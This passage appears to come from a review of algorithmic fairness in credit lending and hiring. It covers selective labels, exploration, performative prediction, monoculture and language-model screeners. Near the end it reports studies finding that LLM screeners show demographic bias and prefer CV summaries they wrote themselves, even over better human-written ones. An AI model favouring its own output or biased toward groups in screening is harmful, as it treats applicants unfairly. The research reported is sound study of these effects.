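Liu and colleagues call the relationship between the first two columns the outcome curve. Approving 60% is better for the group than the most profitable policy. Approving 80% still raises the average score, but by less than the most profitable policy would, which they call relative harm. Approving everyone lowers the average, which they call active harm.

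Where a fairness rule falls on this curve depends partly on the other group. Suppose 80% of group A have a 90% chance of repaying and the rest have a 40% chance. Demographic parity requires the same approval rate in both groups. If group A also has 100 applicants, the most profitable common rate is 60%, which gives group B its best outcome in the table. If group A has 900 applicants, the most profitable common rate is 80%, because turning away so many safe customers in group A would cost more than the bad loans in group B. At that rate, the rule does group B less good than having no rule. If all 900 had a 90% chance of repaying, Northgate would approve everyone in both groups, and group B's average score would fall.

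Equal opportunity, which requires the same approval rate among people who would repay, isn't reliably safer. In the example with 900 applicants, it leads Northgate to approve about 84% of group B, slightly more than demographic parity does, because 16 of the group's 65 or so good payers are among those with a 40% chance of repaying. It can also fail in the opposite direction, by making the lender approve fewer people in a disadvantaged group. This can happen if the group splits sharply into very safe and very risky people, because an ordinary cut-off may then already approve a larger share of its good payers than of the other group's. Liu and colleagues prove that either rule can raise, lower or leave unchanged a group's average score, and that the two can't be ranked in general. Profit maximisation never lowers the average as long as the ratio of the loss from a default to the gain from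 a repayment is higher for the lender than for the borrower, as it is here (four to one against two to one).

They then applied the model to 301,536 American credit scores from 2003, using a population that was 18% Black and 82% white. When a default cost the lender four times what a repayment earned, demographic parity lowered the Black group's average score, while equal opportunity changed it about as much as profit maximisation did. When a default cost ten times as much, the lender's break-even repayment rate was about 91%, and neither rule led it to lend enough to lower that group's average.

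The study simulated loans using real credit scores, and it assumed the gain of 75 points and the loss of 150 rather than measuring them. It estimated the chance of repayment from whether people fell 90 days behind on any account over the following 18 to 24 months, which is a rough guide to how they would handle one new loan. The model also treats a refusal as harmless. *FairSense* (She, Biswas and colleagues, 2025) points out that a refused applicant may apply elsewhere, and that the extra credit checks can lower the score further. If refusals do lasting damage, lending more freely looks better than it does in the table.

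Liu and colleagues also found that fairness rules are more likely to help if the lender underestimates the disadvantaged group's creditworthiness. A lender that mistakes good customers for bad ones lends too little even by its own standards, so a fairness rule can increase lending further before the extra loans do harm.

They suggest a more direct approach, in which the lender decides how much profit to give up and then chooses the cut-off that most raises the disadvantaged group's average score. If Northgate were willing to give up $750 on group B, it would approve 60%. This is a better rule than either kind of parity if the lender can predict how loans affect borrowers, but few lenders have a reason to find out. *Enforcing Delayed-Impact Fairness Guarantees* (Weber, Metevier and colleagues, 2022) offers a training method that lets the user limit the chance of choosing a model with harmful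 long-term effects. This method also needs data on those effects. FairSense is meant for cases where the data don't exist. It simulates a lending system many times under different assumptions about how scores respond, to find which assumptions and design choices matter most.

### What a lender doesn't learn about the people it refuses

Because of selective labels, Northgate can check its estimates only for people who got a loan. To see what this does over time, suppose that 100 people from each of three groups apply every year and that the cut-off is still 80%.

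| | Long credit history | Short history, salaried | Short history, self-employed |
|---|---|---|---|
| True repayment rate | 90% | 74% | 86% |
| First estimate | 90% | 82% | 76% |
| First year | Approved, earns $5,000 | Approved, loses $3,000 | Refused |
| Estimate after first retraining | 90% | 74% | 76% |
| Second year | Approved, earns $5,000 | Refused | Refused |
| Estimate after second retraining | 90% | 74% | 76% |

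The first retraining corrects the estimate that was too high, and yearly profit rises from $2,000 to $5,000. The second changes nothing. Northgate's predictions now match its repayment records perfectly, but it still turns away self-employed people who would bring in another $3,000 a year. In practice the result could be worse, because a model may generalise from one group to another. Because salaried borrowers repaid less often than predicted, it could lower its estimate for everyone with a short history.

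*Fair Decisions Despite Imperfect Predictions* (Kilbertus, Gomez-Rodriguez and colleagues, 2019) proved a general version of this result. If a lender starts with a cut-off that is too strict, applies it without exception, and uses a learning method that changes decisions only when it finds errors in the lender's own data, the lender never reaches the best policy, however much more data of the same kind it collects.

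They illustrated a related problem with simulated applicants based on American credit scores, 80% of them white and 20% Black. An imaginary new bank needed 70% of its loans repaid to make money. It chose a starting cut-off, collected records on the people who scored above it, and trained a model on those records. Starting cut-offs of 650 or more produced essentially useless lending decisions, even with 10,000 sampled scores per model. These policies still satisfied demographic parity, which is a good reason not to judge a lender by that measure alone.

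### Approving some applicants at random

The remedy is exploration, and Kilbertus and colleagues show that a lender can learn the best policy if every kind of applicant has some chance of approval, however small. The lender could choose applicants below the cut-off at random or approve every twentieth one. When it retrains its model, it gives these loans extra weight to make up for their rarity, so a loan that had a one in ten chance of approval counts ten times. In one version of their method, the lender approves everyone it expects to be profitable, and approves others with a probability that falls as their predicted risk rises.

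The cost to Northgate depends on how far below the cut-off it lends. It would need to make about 134 loans to self-employed applicants before a repayment rate of 86% was two standard errors above the 80% it needs. If its estimate of 76% is right, those loans would lose $20 each, or about $2,700 in all. If the rate is actually 86%, Northgate would earn $3,000 more every year. That is a reasonable risk for a lender that can make the loans quickly, but if Northgate approved only ten of these applicants a year, it would need more than 13 years to find out which rate is right.

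Experimental loans to applicants with an estimated 76% chance of repaying would also help the borrowers, whose scores would rise by 21 points on average under the assumptions of Liu and colleagues. The same number of loans to applicants with an estimated 50% chance would lose the lender about $20,000 if the estimate was right, and the borrowers' scores would fall by 38 points on average. So the cheapest experiments for the lender are also the least likely to hurt borrowers. But the lender learns nothing from them about people whom the model has badly underestimated.

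The best evidence that exploration eventually outperforms rigid cut-offs comes from criminal justice rather than lending. Kilbertus and colleagues tested both approaches on records of defendants in Broward County, Florida, hiding the outcome of anyone the policy being tested would not have released. Rigid cut-offs did slightly better at first, but the exploring policies soon overtook them and were ahead after 100 rounds, even counting the early losses. The exploring policies also kept the two racial groups' release rates closer together, although their objective did not require it. Forcing the rates to be equal still reduced the total benefit. The researchers acknowledge that the records themselves probably suffered from selective labels.

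A lender can sometimes get the missing information without making the loans. Blattner and Nelson (2021), in *How Costly is Noise?*, studied American mortgages using credit records for 50 million people. They checked whether applicants who didn't get a mortgage kept up payments on other debts, such as car loans. Among people who did get one, defaults on mortgages and on other debts were highly correlated. They also used a natural experiment in which American banks lend more freely just before regulators examine how well they serve their local communities. The extra borrowers show how people near the cut-off repay. But neither method provides much information about people who have never borrowed.

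### Short credit histories and noisy scores

Blattner and Nelson mainly studied how informative credit scores are for different groups. They found that VantageScore 3.0, a widely used score, predicted default 7% to 9% less well for minority and low-income mortgage applicants than for others, on a standard measure of how well a score separates defaulters from other borrowers. Using a model of mortgage lending, they estimated that the typical error in minority applicants' scores was 2.2 times the error in other applicants' scores.

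Noise of this kind can lead to refusals even when it is equally likely to raise or lower a score. Suppose half of a group would repay 90% of the time and the other half 60% of the time. With a precise score, Northgate can approve the first half. With a completely uninformative score, it can only assign everyone the group average of 75%, so it refuses them all. If that average were above 80%, Northgate would approve everyone. Noise therefore does the most harm to good payers in groups that lenders already consider risky.

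Blattner and Nelson found that better modeling did little to narrow the difference in accuracy between groups. They trained a separate model for each group, gave minority applicants more weight in training, and tried advanced machine learning with hundreds of inputs. About half of the difference came from minority applicants' credit files, which recorded fewer loans, fewer kinds of loan, shorter histories, or past defaults. The rest was concentrated among people with no defaults on file.

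They estimated that equally precise scores would cut the gap in approval rates by about half. Nearly half of the additional approvals for minority applicants would go to people it had been inefficient to refuse, so lenders would gain too. This estimate comes from an economic model that holds everything else in the mortgage market constant. But it is the most promising result in the literature for making lending both fairer and more profitable, because better information reduces the conflict between the two aims.

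People build a fuller credit file mainly by borrowing. Someone who is refused credit will therefore have less on file when they next apply, and that lender's score will also be noisy. Blattner and Nelson call this credit score hysteresis, after the economists' term for unemployment that persists because people have been unemployed. They infer this mechanism from their results and did not follow individuals through it. Pagan and colleagues' scheme would class it as a feature loop, because the decision changes the information available to the next model.

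### Where repeated retraining ends up

All these loops raise the question of whether a lender that keeps retraining its model will ever settle on one. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gave this question its standard mathematical form. A prediction is performative if acting on it changes the outcome, as when a bank charges a high interest rate to a borrower it considers risky and so makes default more likely.

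Let θ stand for the settings of a model, and D(θ) for the data that appear once a lender uses that model. Retraining picks the settings with the lowest average error on the data produced by the previous model:

θ(next) = the θ′ that minimises average error on D(θ)

A model is performatively stable if retraining it on the data it produces leaves it unchanged, because it is already the best possible fit to that data.

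Suppose Northgate charges more when it predicts more defaults, and the higher charges cause more borrowers to default, so the true default rate is 10% plus half the predicted rate. If Northgate starts by predicting 10%, it sees a default rate of 15%. It then predicts 15% and sees 17.5%. Over further rounds the rate approaches 20%, where it stabilizes because 10% plus half of 20% is 20%. The prediction is then accurate, but half of the defaults happen because Northgate charged more in response to it.

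Retraining works here because each round halves the remaining distance. Perdomo and colleagues prove that it always leads to a single stable point if

ε < γ / β

Here ε measures how far the data can shift when the model changes by one unit, while γ and β describe the error measure that the lender minimises. A large γ means the error rises steeply on either side of the best model, so a small shift in the data can't move that model far. A large β means the slope of the error can change quickly as the model or the data change. Each round multiplies the distance from the stable point by at most εβ/γ. With squared error and a single predicted number, as in the example, γ and β are equal, so the condition is that ε is below 1, and in the example it was 0.5.

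If the condition fails, retraining may never settle. In one of their examples, everyone's outcome is 0 when the prediction is at least a half and 1 when it is lower, so the retrained model's prediction alternates between 0 and 1 forever. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, still gives the 2020 theorem as the basic result on convergence. *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* (Khorsandi, Gupta and Mofakhami, 2024) showed that retraining on records from earlier rounds as well as the latest reaches a stable point in a wider range of cases.

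The theorem doesn't cover Northgate's self-employed applicants, because a rigid cut-off makes the data change abruptly when an estimate crosses 80%, and no fixed ε can describe that change. There are then at least two stable points. If Northgate estimates 76%, it refuses the self-employed applicants and never gets the repayment data that would correct the estimate. If it estimates 86%, it approves them and their repayments match the estimate. Its starting estimate determines which point it reaches.

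### Why a stable model can still be unfair

Stability means only that the model fits the data it helps create. In the interest rate example, if 10% of group A and 12% of group B would default before any effect of pricing, their stable default rates are 20% and 24%. Retraining removes any prejudice in the initial predictions, because each group reaches its stable rate wherever the model started. But it also permanently doubles the real difference between the groups, from two percentage points to four.

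Choosing the model with the lowest error after accounting for its own influence could make this worse. In another example from Perdomo and colleagues, a score nudges people towards the outcome it predicts. In one version, people with the better feature would succeed 70% of the time without any nudge. The stable model predicts 75% for them, and 75% succeed. The model with the lowest error predicts 83%, but only 77% succeed. Overstating the difference between people lowers its overall error because it pushes their chances of success closer to 0% or 100%, which makes their outcomes easier to predict.

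*Addressing Polarization and Unfairness in Performative Prediction* (Jin, Liu and colleagues, 2024) gives two small examples of unfair stable points. In the first, 70% of users belong to one group and 30% to another, and the groups need different predictions. A single model that minimises average error fits the larger group better, so some of the smaller group leave and the next model fits that group even worse. The larger group makes up 74% of users after one round and eventually 100%, at which point the model makes no errors because the users it fitted badly have all left.

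The second example resembles lending more closely. Two groups are equally qualified, and anyone with a true score of at least 0.5 deserves approval. People in the first group can inflate their scores a lot, while people in the second can do so very little. The model raises its cut-off to 0.625 to allow for the inflation. It then classifies everyone in the first group correctly but only 88% of the second. All of the errors are refusals of qualified people, and they affect nearly a quarter of those qualified in the second group. The assumption that some people can raise their scores more easily than others is plausible for credit. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) cites work by Ustun and colleagues, who found that people with low incomes and high debts face greater obstacles to turning a refusal into an approval.

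Adding an ordinary fairness penalty in each round may not fix such a system. Jin and colleagues show that common penalties and reweighting methods can stop retraining from settling, and they propose alternatives that keep it stable. Somerstep, Ritov and Sun (2024) are more optimistic in *Algorithmic Fairness in Performative Policy Learning*, where they argue that if decisions change people, a policymaker can choose decisions that reduce the differences between groups over time. Kleinberg and colleagues' proof that several fairness measures can't hold together applies only while the groups have different rates of success. In principle, a lender could escape the conflict by helping the disadvantaged group become better borrowers, but a commercial lender would pay for that improvement while its competitors shared the benefit.

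None of these mathematical studies followed a real lender through several rounds of retraining. They show what a feedback loop can do under stated conditions. Each lender would have to measure how strongly defaults respond to interest rates and how many refused customers stop applying.

### What fairness costs a lender

The theoretical case that fairness costs money comes from Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues' *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness* (2017). They wrote about courts deciding whom to detain before trial, but the argument also applies to loans. If a lender knows each applicant's true chance of repayment, the most profitable rule is a single cut-off for everyone. The best rule that achieves demographic parity generally has a different cut-off for each group. Under that rule, the lender must approve some applicants below its break-even point or refuse some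 above it, and either choice reduces profit. In data from Broward County, they found that the equivalent loss of public safety could be large.

They also defend the single cut-off as fair in itself, since it holds everyone to the same standard. That is reasonable if the estimates are equally accurate for everyone. Blattner and Nelson's results suggest that they aren't in mortgage lending, so two applicants who face the same cut-off may not have the same chance to show that they meet it.

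The proof compares each fairness rule with the best possible unconstrained rule, which no constraint can improve on. Real lenders start from imperfect models, so a change that makes lending fairer could also make it more profitable, as approving Northgate's self-employed applicants would. Corbett-Davies and colleagues make clear that the proof also counts only immediate gains and losses.

In 2021, Rodolfa and colleagues reached a very different conclusion, observing "negligible fairness–accuracy trade-offs" in public policy. They studied public programmes, which don't lose money on each additional person in the way a lender does. But their result is easier to reconcile with the proof than it seems, because the first steps towards equality cost even a lender little.

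Suppose Northgate has ten applicants at each percentage point of repayment probability. If it lowers its cut-off for one group from 80% to 78%, it makes 20 more loans and loses about $5 on each, or $100 in all. If it lowers the cut-off to 70%, it makes 100 more loans and loses about $25 on each, or $2,500 in all, which is 25 times the loss for five times as many loans. Fairness will therefore appear nearly free in a study of modest improvements and expensive in one that requires exact equality between very different groups.

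The cost also depends on the definition of fairness. Kozodoi and colleagues (2022) compared fairness measures and methods for achieving them in credit scoring, using profit as well as accuracy. *Effort-Centric Fairness in Lending Decisions* (2026), which appears to describe the same study, reports that different definitions led to markedly different profits and approval rates. According to *A Rank Graduation metric for Algorithmic fairness* (2026), a 2022 study of profit-focused credit models favoured separation, a stricter version of equal opportunity that requires error rates to be equal across groups, both among good payers and among defaulters. The study favoured it because refusing a good customer and accepting a bad one cost a lender very different amounts, and separation considers the two errors individually.

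More accurate models don't reliably make lending more or less equal. *Effort-Centric Fairness in Lending Decisions* describes work by Fuster and colleagues (2022) on American mortgages, which found that machine learning improved predictions and expanded credit overall but could widen the gap in interest rates between racial groups. *A Rank Graduation metric for Algorithmic fairness* describes work by Bono and colleagues on a large British credit dataset, where machine learning improved accuracy without systematically making fairness worse. The two studies looked at different countries and outcomes, so both may well be right, and a lender would have to test its own model.

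*Algorithmic Bias in Lending* (2025), an audit of an American online lender, used a profit-based test for discrimination proposed by the economist Gary Becker. If a lender holds one group to a higher standard, it turns away profitable customers from that group, so the loans it does make to the group should earn more than its other loans. The audit found that loans to Black borrowers earned less than loans to other racial groups, and that loans to men earned less than loans to women. By Becker's test, the lender held Black borrowers to a lower standard than other racial groups, and women to a higher standard than men. Average profits are an imperfect guide, because they can differ between groups even when the lender uses the same cut-off for each.

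The audit links these gaps to a miscalibrated risk model. Adding race and gender to the model would correct it, but American fair lending law forbids that. The correction would presumably help women and make credit harder to get or more expensive for Black borrowers. This would be fairer if fairness means calibration, but not if it means equal access to credit.

### Searching for a less discriminatory model

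Lenders may be able to narrow gaps between groups by choosing a different model, without changing their cut-offs. Credit records contain a lot of overlapping information, so models that weigh it differently can be almost equally accurate overall while approving different people. One model might rely on the length of a credit history and another on how regularly someone pays rent. If both earn the same profit but the second approves more people from a disadvantaged group, the lender can switch to it at no cost. Lawyers call the second model a less discriminatory alternative.

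The practical question is how much profit a lender should give up for a smaller gap. *Algorithmic UDAP* (2025) finds that American courts and regulators have used several standards, from "equally effective" to "approximately equally effective", without defining them precisely. Few lenders apply rigid rules, and practitioners want clearer guidance. The difference between the two phrases could matter a great deal because, under the calculation above, a lender that tolerated even a very small loss could make noticeably more loans to the disadvantaged group, while a lender that tolerated none might be unable to make any more.

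A search can also select a model that looks fairer only because of measurement error. Suppose Northgate trains 100 models that all have the same true gap in approval rates, and measures each gap with a typical error of one percentage point. If the errors are independent, the smallest measured gap will be about 2.5 points below the true gap. Testing every model on the same applicants correlates the errors, which reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. Northgate should therefore check the chosen model on applicants who weren't used in the search.

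It also has to decide when to stop looking, since another hundred models might always include a better one. *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025) treats this as a statistical problem. *Selecting for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025) proposes a framework for choosing between candidates when fairness and accuracy conflict. But if the search uses only records of approved loans, none of the candidate models will have data on how Northgate's self-employed applicants repay.

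### Whether profit is the right yardstick

In *Fairness, Equality, and Power in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2021), the economist Maximilian Kasy and his coauthor Rediet Abebe argue that the usual definitions of fairness accept unequal treatment whenever merit justifies it, and that merit means whatever serves the decision-maker's objective. Under these definitions, a bank that refuses an unprofitable applicant has treated that person fairly. Kasy and Abebe would instead judge a system by its effect on people's welfare, and would also ask who gets to choose its objective.

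The two break-even points show where this objection is strongest. On average, lending to an applicant with a 75% chance of repaying costs Northgate $25 and gains the applicant 19 points. The loan is a mistake judged by profit alone, but it may well be worth $25 if the borrower's interests count too. Northgate is unlikely to spend the money voluntarily, and if a law made it lend, it might raise its prices or leave the market. A government that valued the benefit could pay the $25 itself, for example by guaranteeing part of the loan.

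Kasy and Abebe also criticise fairness measures for comparing groups and ignoring inequality within them. The same criticism applies to Liu and colleagues' averages. If Northgate lends to 30 people with a 75% chance of repaying, seven or eight will default and lose 150 points each, even though the average rises.

When applicants have less than a 67% chance of repaying, lending to them isn't justified even if profit is ignored, because these borrowers also end up worse off on average. Cheaper credit might help some of them, if high interest is part of why they would default, but others need money they don't have to repay.

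## Hiring software that learns from past hiring

An employer that screens job applications with software has the same problem of selective labels as Northgate, because it never learns how the people it rejects would have done. Hiring has the added difficulty that most of the outcomes an employer records are someone's opinion of the applicant, whereas a borrower repays or doesn't regardless of what the lender thinks of them.

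### What a screening tool predicts

| Label the model learns to predict | Whose earlier choices it records |
|---|---|
| A recruiter chose to interview the applicant | The recruiter's |
| The firm hired the applicant, with everyone it didn't interview counted as a failure | The recruiter's and the interviewers' |
| The firm made an offer or a hire, among people it interviewed | The interviewers', and the applicant's if the label requires acceptance |
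| The employee got a good rating or a promotion, or stayed a long time | The managers', and everyone's who decided on the hire |

The first two labels are common because they let a vendor train on every application, including the great majority that employers reject immediately. *Hiring as Exploration* (Li, Raymond and Bergman, 2025) avoids both labels because they conflate a recruiter's decision with the quality of that decision. If recruiters never interview graduates of a certain college, the first label trains the model to reject those graduates too, and the second records them all as failures. The paper cites work by Rambachan and Roth, who found that models trained in these ways tend to be more biased against racial minorities.

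Labels from later stages are closer to what the employer wants, but they cover fewer people. At the firm that Li and colleagues studied, only 296 of nearly 49,000 applicants in the training data had job performance ratings. How long someone stays also depends on how the employer treats them. If women leave a team because of its manager, a model that predicts length of stay may give the next woman who applies a lower score.

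Amazon's abandoned CV-scoring tool is the best-known failure. As Dastin (2018) reported in *Amazon Scraps Secret AI Recruiting Tool that Showed Bias Against Women*, a team at the company began work in 2014 on software to rate applicants from one to five stars. The models learned from ten years of CVs, most of them from men, according to Recruiter's *Amazon abandons AI recruiting tool as it discriminated against women* (2018). They marked down CVs containing the word "women", as in a women's crew team captain. Amazon made the software treat such terms as neutral, but couldn't be sure the models wouldn't discriminate in other ways, and gave up the tool by early 2017, according to Privacy International's *After three years, Amazon stopped using an AI-based hiring tool*.

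### A bonus for uncertainty

Li and colleagues tested whether exploration, the remedy for selective labels in lending, would also work in hiring. They used 88,666 applications made to a Fortune 500 company from January 2016 to April 2019, for jobs in areas such as consulting, financial analysis and data science. The company's recruiters rejected 95% of applicants based on their CVs, and 10% of interviews led to a hire. Black and Hispanic people made up 13% of applicants but under 5% of hires.

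Interviews take up skilled employees' time, so the team designed its two models to find interviewees whom the firm would go on to hire. It first trained both models on the records of people interviewed in 2016 and 2017. The models then worked through the applications from 2018 and 2019 in batches of 100, with retraining after each batch, and picked as many people as the recruiters had.

The first model only exploited past data. It scored each applicant by the predicted chance that the firm would hire them after an interview. The second added a bonus for uncertainty:

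score = predicted chance of being hired + 1.96 × *B*

*B* = √((*x* − *x̄*)ᵀ *V*⁻¹ (*x* − *x̄*))

Here *x* lists the applicant's characteristics, *x̄* is the average, and *V* measures how much the people in the training records vary on those characteristics. *B* is large for applicants who differ from the average in ways that few past interviewees did. The multiplier of 1.96 makes the score roughly the top of a 95% confidence range, so the model ranks people by how good they could plausibly be.

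In a simplified case, the only characteristic is a theatre degree, which 50 of 1,000 past interviewees had. The rule gives theatre graduates a bonus of 27 percentage points and everyone else 1.4 points. A theatre graduate with a predicted 10% chance of being hired therefore scores 37%, ahead of an applicant without the degree whose predicted chance is 30%. If the firm then interviews 50 more theatre graduates and hires five, the prediction stays at 10%, the bonus shrinks to 19 points and the other applicant moves ahead. If it hires 20, the prediction rises to 25% and theatre graduates keep getting interviews.

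| | Recruiters | Model that only exploits | Model with the bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black or Hispanic share of those selected | 9.4% | 4.2% | 24.3% |
| Women's share of those selected | 34% | 41% | 38% |
| Share of those selected whom the firm would hire | 10% | 32% | 27% |

The demographic figures come straight from the applications, while the two models' hire rates are estimates. Neither model was instructed to increase diversity. Black and Hispanic applicants got slightly larger bonuses on average because they were rarer in the records and their other characteristics tended to be rarer too.

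Exploration also reduced the Asian share of those selected, from 57% under the recruiters to 43%, although Asian people made up 58% of applicants. This was partly because being Asian was so common in the records that it reduced an applicant's bonus. When the team removed race, ethnicity and gender from the model, the Asian share rose to 63% and the Black and Hispanic share fell to 14%, which was still above the recruiters' figure. The estimated hire rate fell only modestly. An employer worried about the legal risk of scoring people by race could therefore leave out these characteristics and still keep part of the gain in diversity.

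### Estimating outcomes for people who never got an interview

Nobody ran these models live, so the team used three methods to estimate how applicants the recruiters had rejected would have done.

The simplest comparison looked only at people who were interviewed. When the exploiting model and the recruiters disagreed about whom to prefer, the firm hired 17% to 20% of the model's choices and 5% to 8% of the recruiters'. But this comparison could be unfair to the recruiters, who may have been most useful in rejecting hopeless candidates before the interview stage.

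The second method gives extra weight to the kinds of people recruiters rarely interviewed, so that the records represent everyone a model would choose. Kilbertus and colleagues weight rarely approved loans in the same way. This method produced the 32% and 27% in the table. It works only if recruiters weren't using information missing from the data to pick the best theatre graduates. That assumption is plausible at this firm because recruiters never met applicants and the hiring software reduced each application to a standard set of fields.

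The firm also assigned applicants to recruiters at random, which allows a check on whether recruiters could spot quality that the data missed. Some recruiters were much more lenient than others. If recruiters had this ability, the applicants chosen by the strict ones should have done better in interviews, but they didn't.

The third method also used the random assignment of applicants to recruiters. Some applicants got an interview only because they were assigned a lenient recruiter. Among these borderline applicants, the firm hired those with high scores from either model more often than those with low scores. High scorers were more likely to be Black or Hispanic under the model with the bonus, and less likely under the model without it.

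The models did better than the recruiters under all three methods, which makes the result fairly convincing for this firm. A live trial could still turn out differently, because a model in the reconstruction could learn only from people whom both it and a recruiter had selected. It therefore learned more slowly than it would have in use.

### Why exploration served the firm as well

The proof by Corbett-Davies and colleagues that fairness costs money applies to a firm that already makes the best possible choices, but this firm was far from doing so. Among the people it interviewed, recruiters' preferences were almost unrelated to who got hired, so it could have chosen interviewees who were both more diverse and more likely to succeed.

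However, most of the gain in hire rates came from replacing the recruiters' judgement with a model, not from exploring. The exploiting model's hire rate was 32%, five points higher than the exploring model's. Exploration seems to have lowered the hire rate in the short run, although the estimates were too noisy to tell the two models apart over time, and by April 2019 they were about level. Li and colleagues found no sign that either model learned much in those 16 months.

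Their evidence that exploration speeds up learning comes from a simulation in which they made the quality of Black applicants rise steadily through 2018, until the firm would have hired all of them. The model with the exploration bonus learned this well before the other model, which rarely selected Black applicants and so had little data to learn from. When the team instead simulated a fall in the quality of minority applicants, the exploring model sharply cut the number it selected.

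A quota can't adjust in this way. The team tested one by making the exploiting model's choices match the make-up of each batch of 100 applicants, and the estimated hire rate dropped to about 10%. The quota forced the model to take about one Black or Hispanic applicant per batch, however many strong ones there were. A quota over a whole year would be less rigid, so this result is stronger evidence about quotas on small batches than about quotas in general.

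Exploration corrects only the first stage of hiring. The model still learns from interviewers' decisions, so if interviewers are prejudiced against a group, it will learn to stop sending them candidates from that group. Li and colleagues had too few performance ratings to rule this out. They also note that the advantage of exploring could shrink if every employer did it, because firms would then compete for the same overlooked candidates.

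### Many employers, one vendor

An applicant whom one employer misjudges can usually try another, but this helps less if both use the same software, which researchers call algorithmic monoculture. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021), Kleinberg and Raghavan modelled firms that can either buy a vendor's ranking of applicants or rely on their own recruiters, who are less accurate but make independent mistakes. *Strategic Hiring under Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) summarises their result as showing that firms sharing an algorithm can end up with weaker hires.

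Suppose two firms each want to hire one of three applicants. One applicant is strong, the other two are weak, and a coin toss decides which firm chooses first. The vendor's ranking puts the strong applicant first 60% of the time, second 20% and last 20%. Each firm's own recruiters put the strong applicant first 50% of the time, second 30% and last 20%. The table shows a firm's chance of getting the strong applicant.

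| | The other firm uses the vendor | The other firm uses its own recruiters |
|---|---|---|
| This firm uses the vendor | 40% | 47.5% |
| This firm uses its own recruiters | 38% | 41.3% |

Each firm does better by buying the ranking, whatever the other firm does. But when both buy it, each has a 40% chance, slightly worse than if neither had bought it. When the shared ranking wrongly puts a weak applicant first, the second firm takes the next name on the same faulty list, whereas a separate recruiter would have assessed the applicants independently.

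*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) uses records of about 4.2 million applications to 156 employers between 2018 and 2022. The records come from pymetrics, a hiring-software vendor that has job applicants play online games meant to measure traits such as processing speed and willingness to take risks. For each client, pymetrics trains a model to distinguish at least 50 current employees in the role from random people in its database. The model therefore scores applicants on their resemblance to people the employer has already hired. On average, the software recommends 58% of applicants for a position, and employers usually reject the rest without human review.

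American regulators treat a hiring process as suspect if it selects one group at less than four-fifths of the rate of the most selected group and the difference is statistically significant. Across all applications, pymetrics passed this test, recommending 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of white ones, a ratio of 0.90. But the guidance applies to each job separately, and 10.6% of positions failed the test for Black applicants. Those positions received 26% of all applications from Black people. This data covers only the roughly 40% of applicants who reported their race, and Bommasani and colleagues expect the figures to understate the problem. The games contain no overt information about race, and the company tries to remove bias from every model.

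The same people were also rejected repeatedly. Of applicants who tried four positions, 10% got no recommendation, and of those who tried ten, 4% got none. If each position had independently rejected applicants at the average rate of 42%, those figures would be about 3% and 0.02%. This is partly because pymetrics reuses an applicant's game results for 330 days, so poor results can count against them for most of a year. Also, 42 of the models served more than one employer.

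Independence is a demanding standard, though, because if the games measure something employers really need, people who lack it should do badly everywhere. The researchers respond with data from an earlier experiment in which Kline and colleagues sent 83,000 invented applications to 108 large American companies. Repeated rejection was no more common in that experiment than chance would produce. But Kline's team had designed the applications to be equally appealing, so employers had little reason to agree on whom to reject. The comparison therefore can't show how much ordinary recruiters would agree about real people.

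The researchers also had pymetrics run 939 applicants through 495 of its models. Every applicant got a recommendation from at least 52 of them, but people don't apply for every job. Applicants seeking jobs like those they had already applied for would need to make 25 applications to bring the risk of being rejected every time below 0.1%. Ten would be enough if the models' decisions were independent.

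*Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026), a philosophical reply to worries about exclusion, focuses instead on which candidates ultimately get jobs. This is a useful correction because firms with vacancies have to hire someone, and a person rejected everywhere may leave a place for someone else. But a person who is turned down for every job because of one error still has a complaint.

### Language models as screeners

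Employers increasingly screen applicants with large language models, the kind of software behind chatbots. Even if a firm doesn't train the model on its own hiring records, the model has tendencies from its developer's training, and these can change with a new version. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) tested 14 models on pairs of applications. Among OpenAI's models, one from 2023 favoured white applicants by 2.1 percentage points, one from 2024 favoured Black applicants by 0.6 points, and one from 2026 showed no gap. An employer that upgrades its software may therefore unintentionally change which applicants it favours, and an audit of the old version won't detect the change.

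Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026), in *Monocultural Biases*, looked for the stage at which such biases enter. For each of ten openly available models, they compared the base version, trained only to predict text, with the finished version, trained further to follow instructions. Each version chose between two invented applicants for a vacancy, and the researchers varied one applicant's name and graduation date to signal race, sex and age.

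The finished models were better at picking the applicant whose skills and experience suited the job. They also made the same decisions much more often, and the share of applicants rejected by all ten rose from 5.6% to 17.3%. Some of that overlap comes from more accurate rejection of weak candidates. But the further training also made the models 3.6% less likely to choose older applicants, and all ten models rejected between 12.2% and 21.7% of applicants, depending on the demographic group. In one family of models whose training stages were public, the stage that most improved selection also most increased the age bias. All ten models were small enough to run on a single chip, so the largest commercial models may behave differently.

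Using several vendors might not restore independent judgement, since those ten models came from ten different developers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found somewhat more exclusion when firms all used one company's models, or all used the latest ones, than when they chose models at random.

The way a CV is written also affects screening decisions. Chen and Xiao (2026), in *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening*, gave six open models the same qualifications in different wording and layouts, and the models' decisions varied. The largest effect so far comes from who wrote the text. Xu, Li and Jiang (2025), in *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, took 2,245 CVs written before chatbots were common and had language models write a new summary for each from the rest of the CV. Each model then chose between its own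 summary and the human one.

The larger models had a self-preference of 67% to 82% after adjustment for measures of writing quality. Self-preference here is the difference between two probabilities, so 82% means the model picked its own summary about 91 times in 100. The three models compared with human readers often picked their own summary even when the readers thought the human-written one was better. In simulated shortlists, applicants who used the same model as the employer were 23% to 60% more likely to get an interview, depending on the occupation.

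These numbers probably exaggerate the effect in a real hiring process. The models, most of them from 2024, saw only the summaries, without the work history or a job description. Part of the effect may also be a preference for machine-written prose in general rather than for a model's own writing, since GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, preferred summaries by the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 to its own. *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models* (2026) likewise reports a preference that doesn't depend on the candidate's quality.

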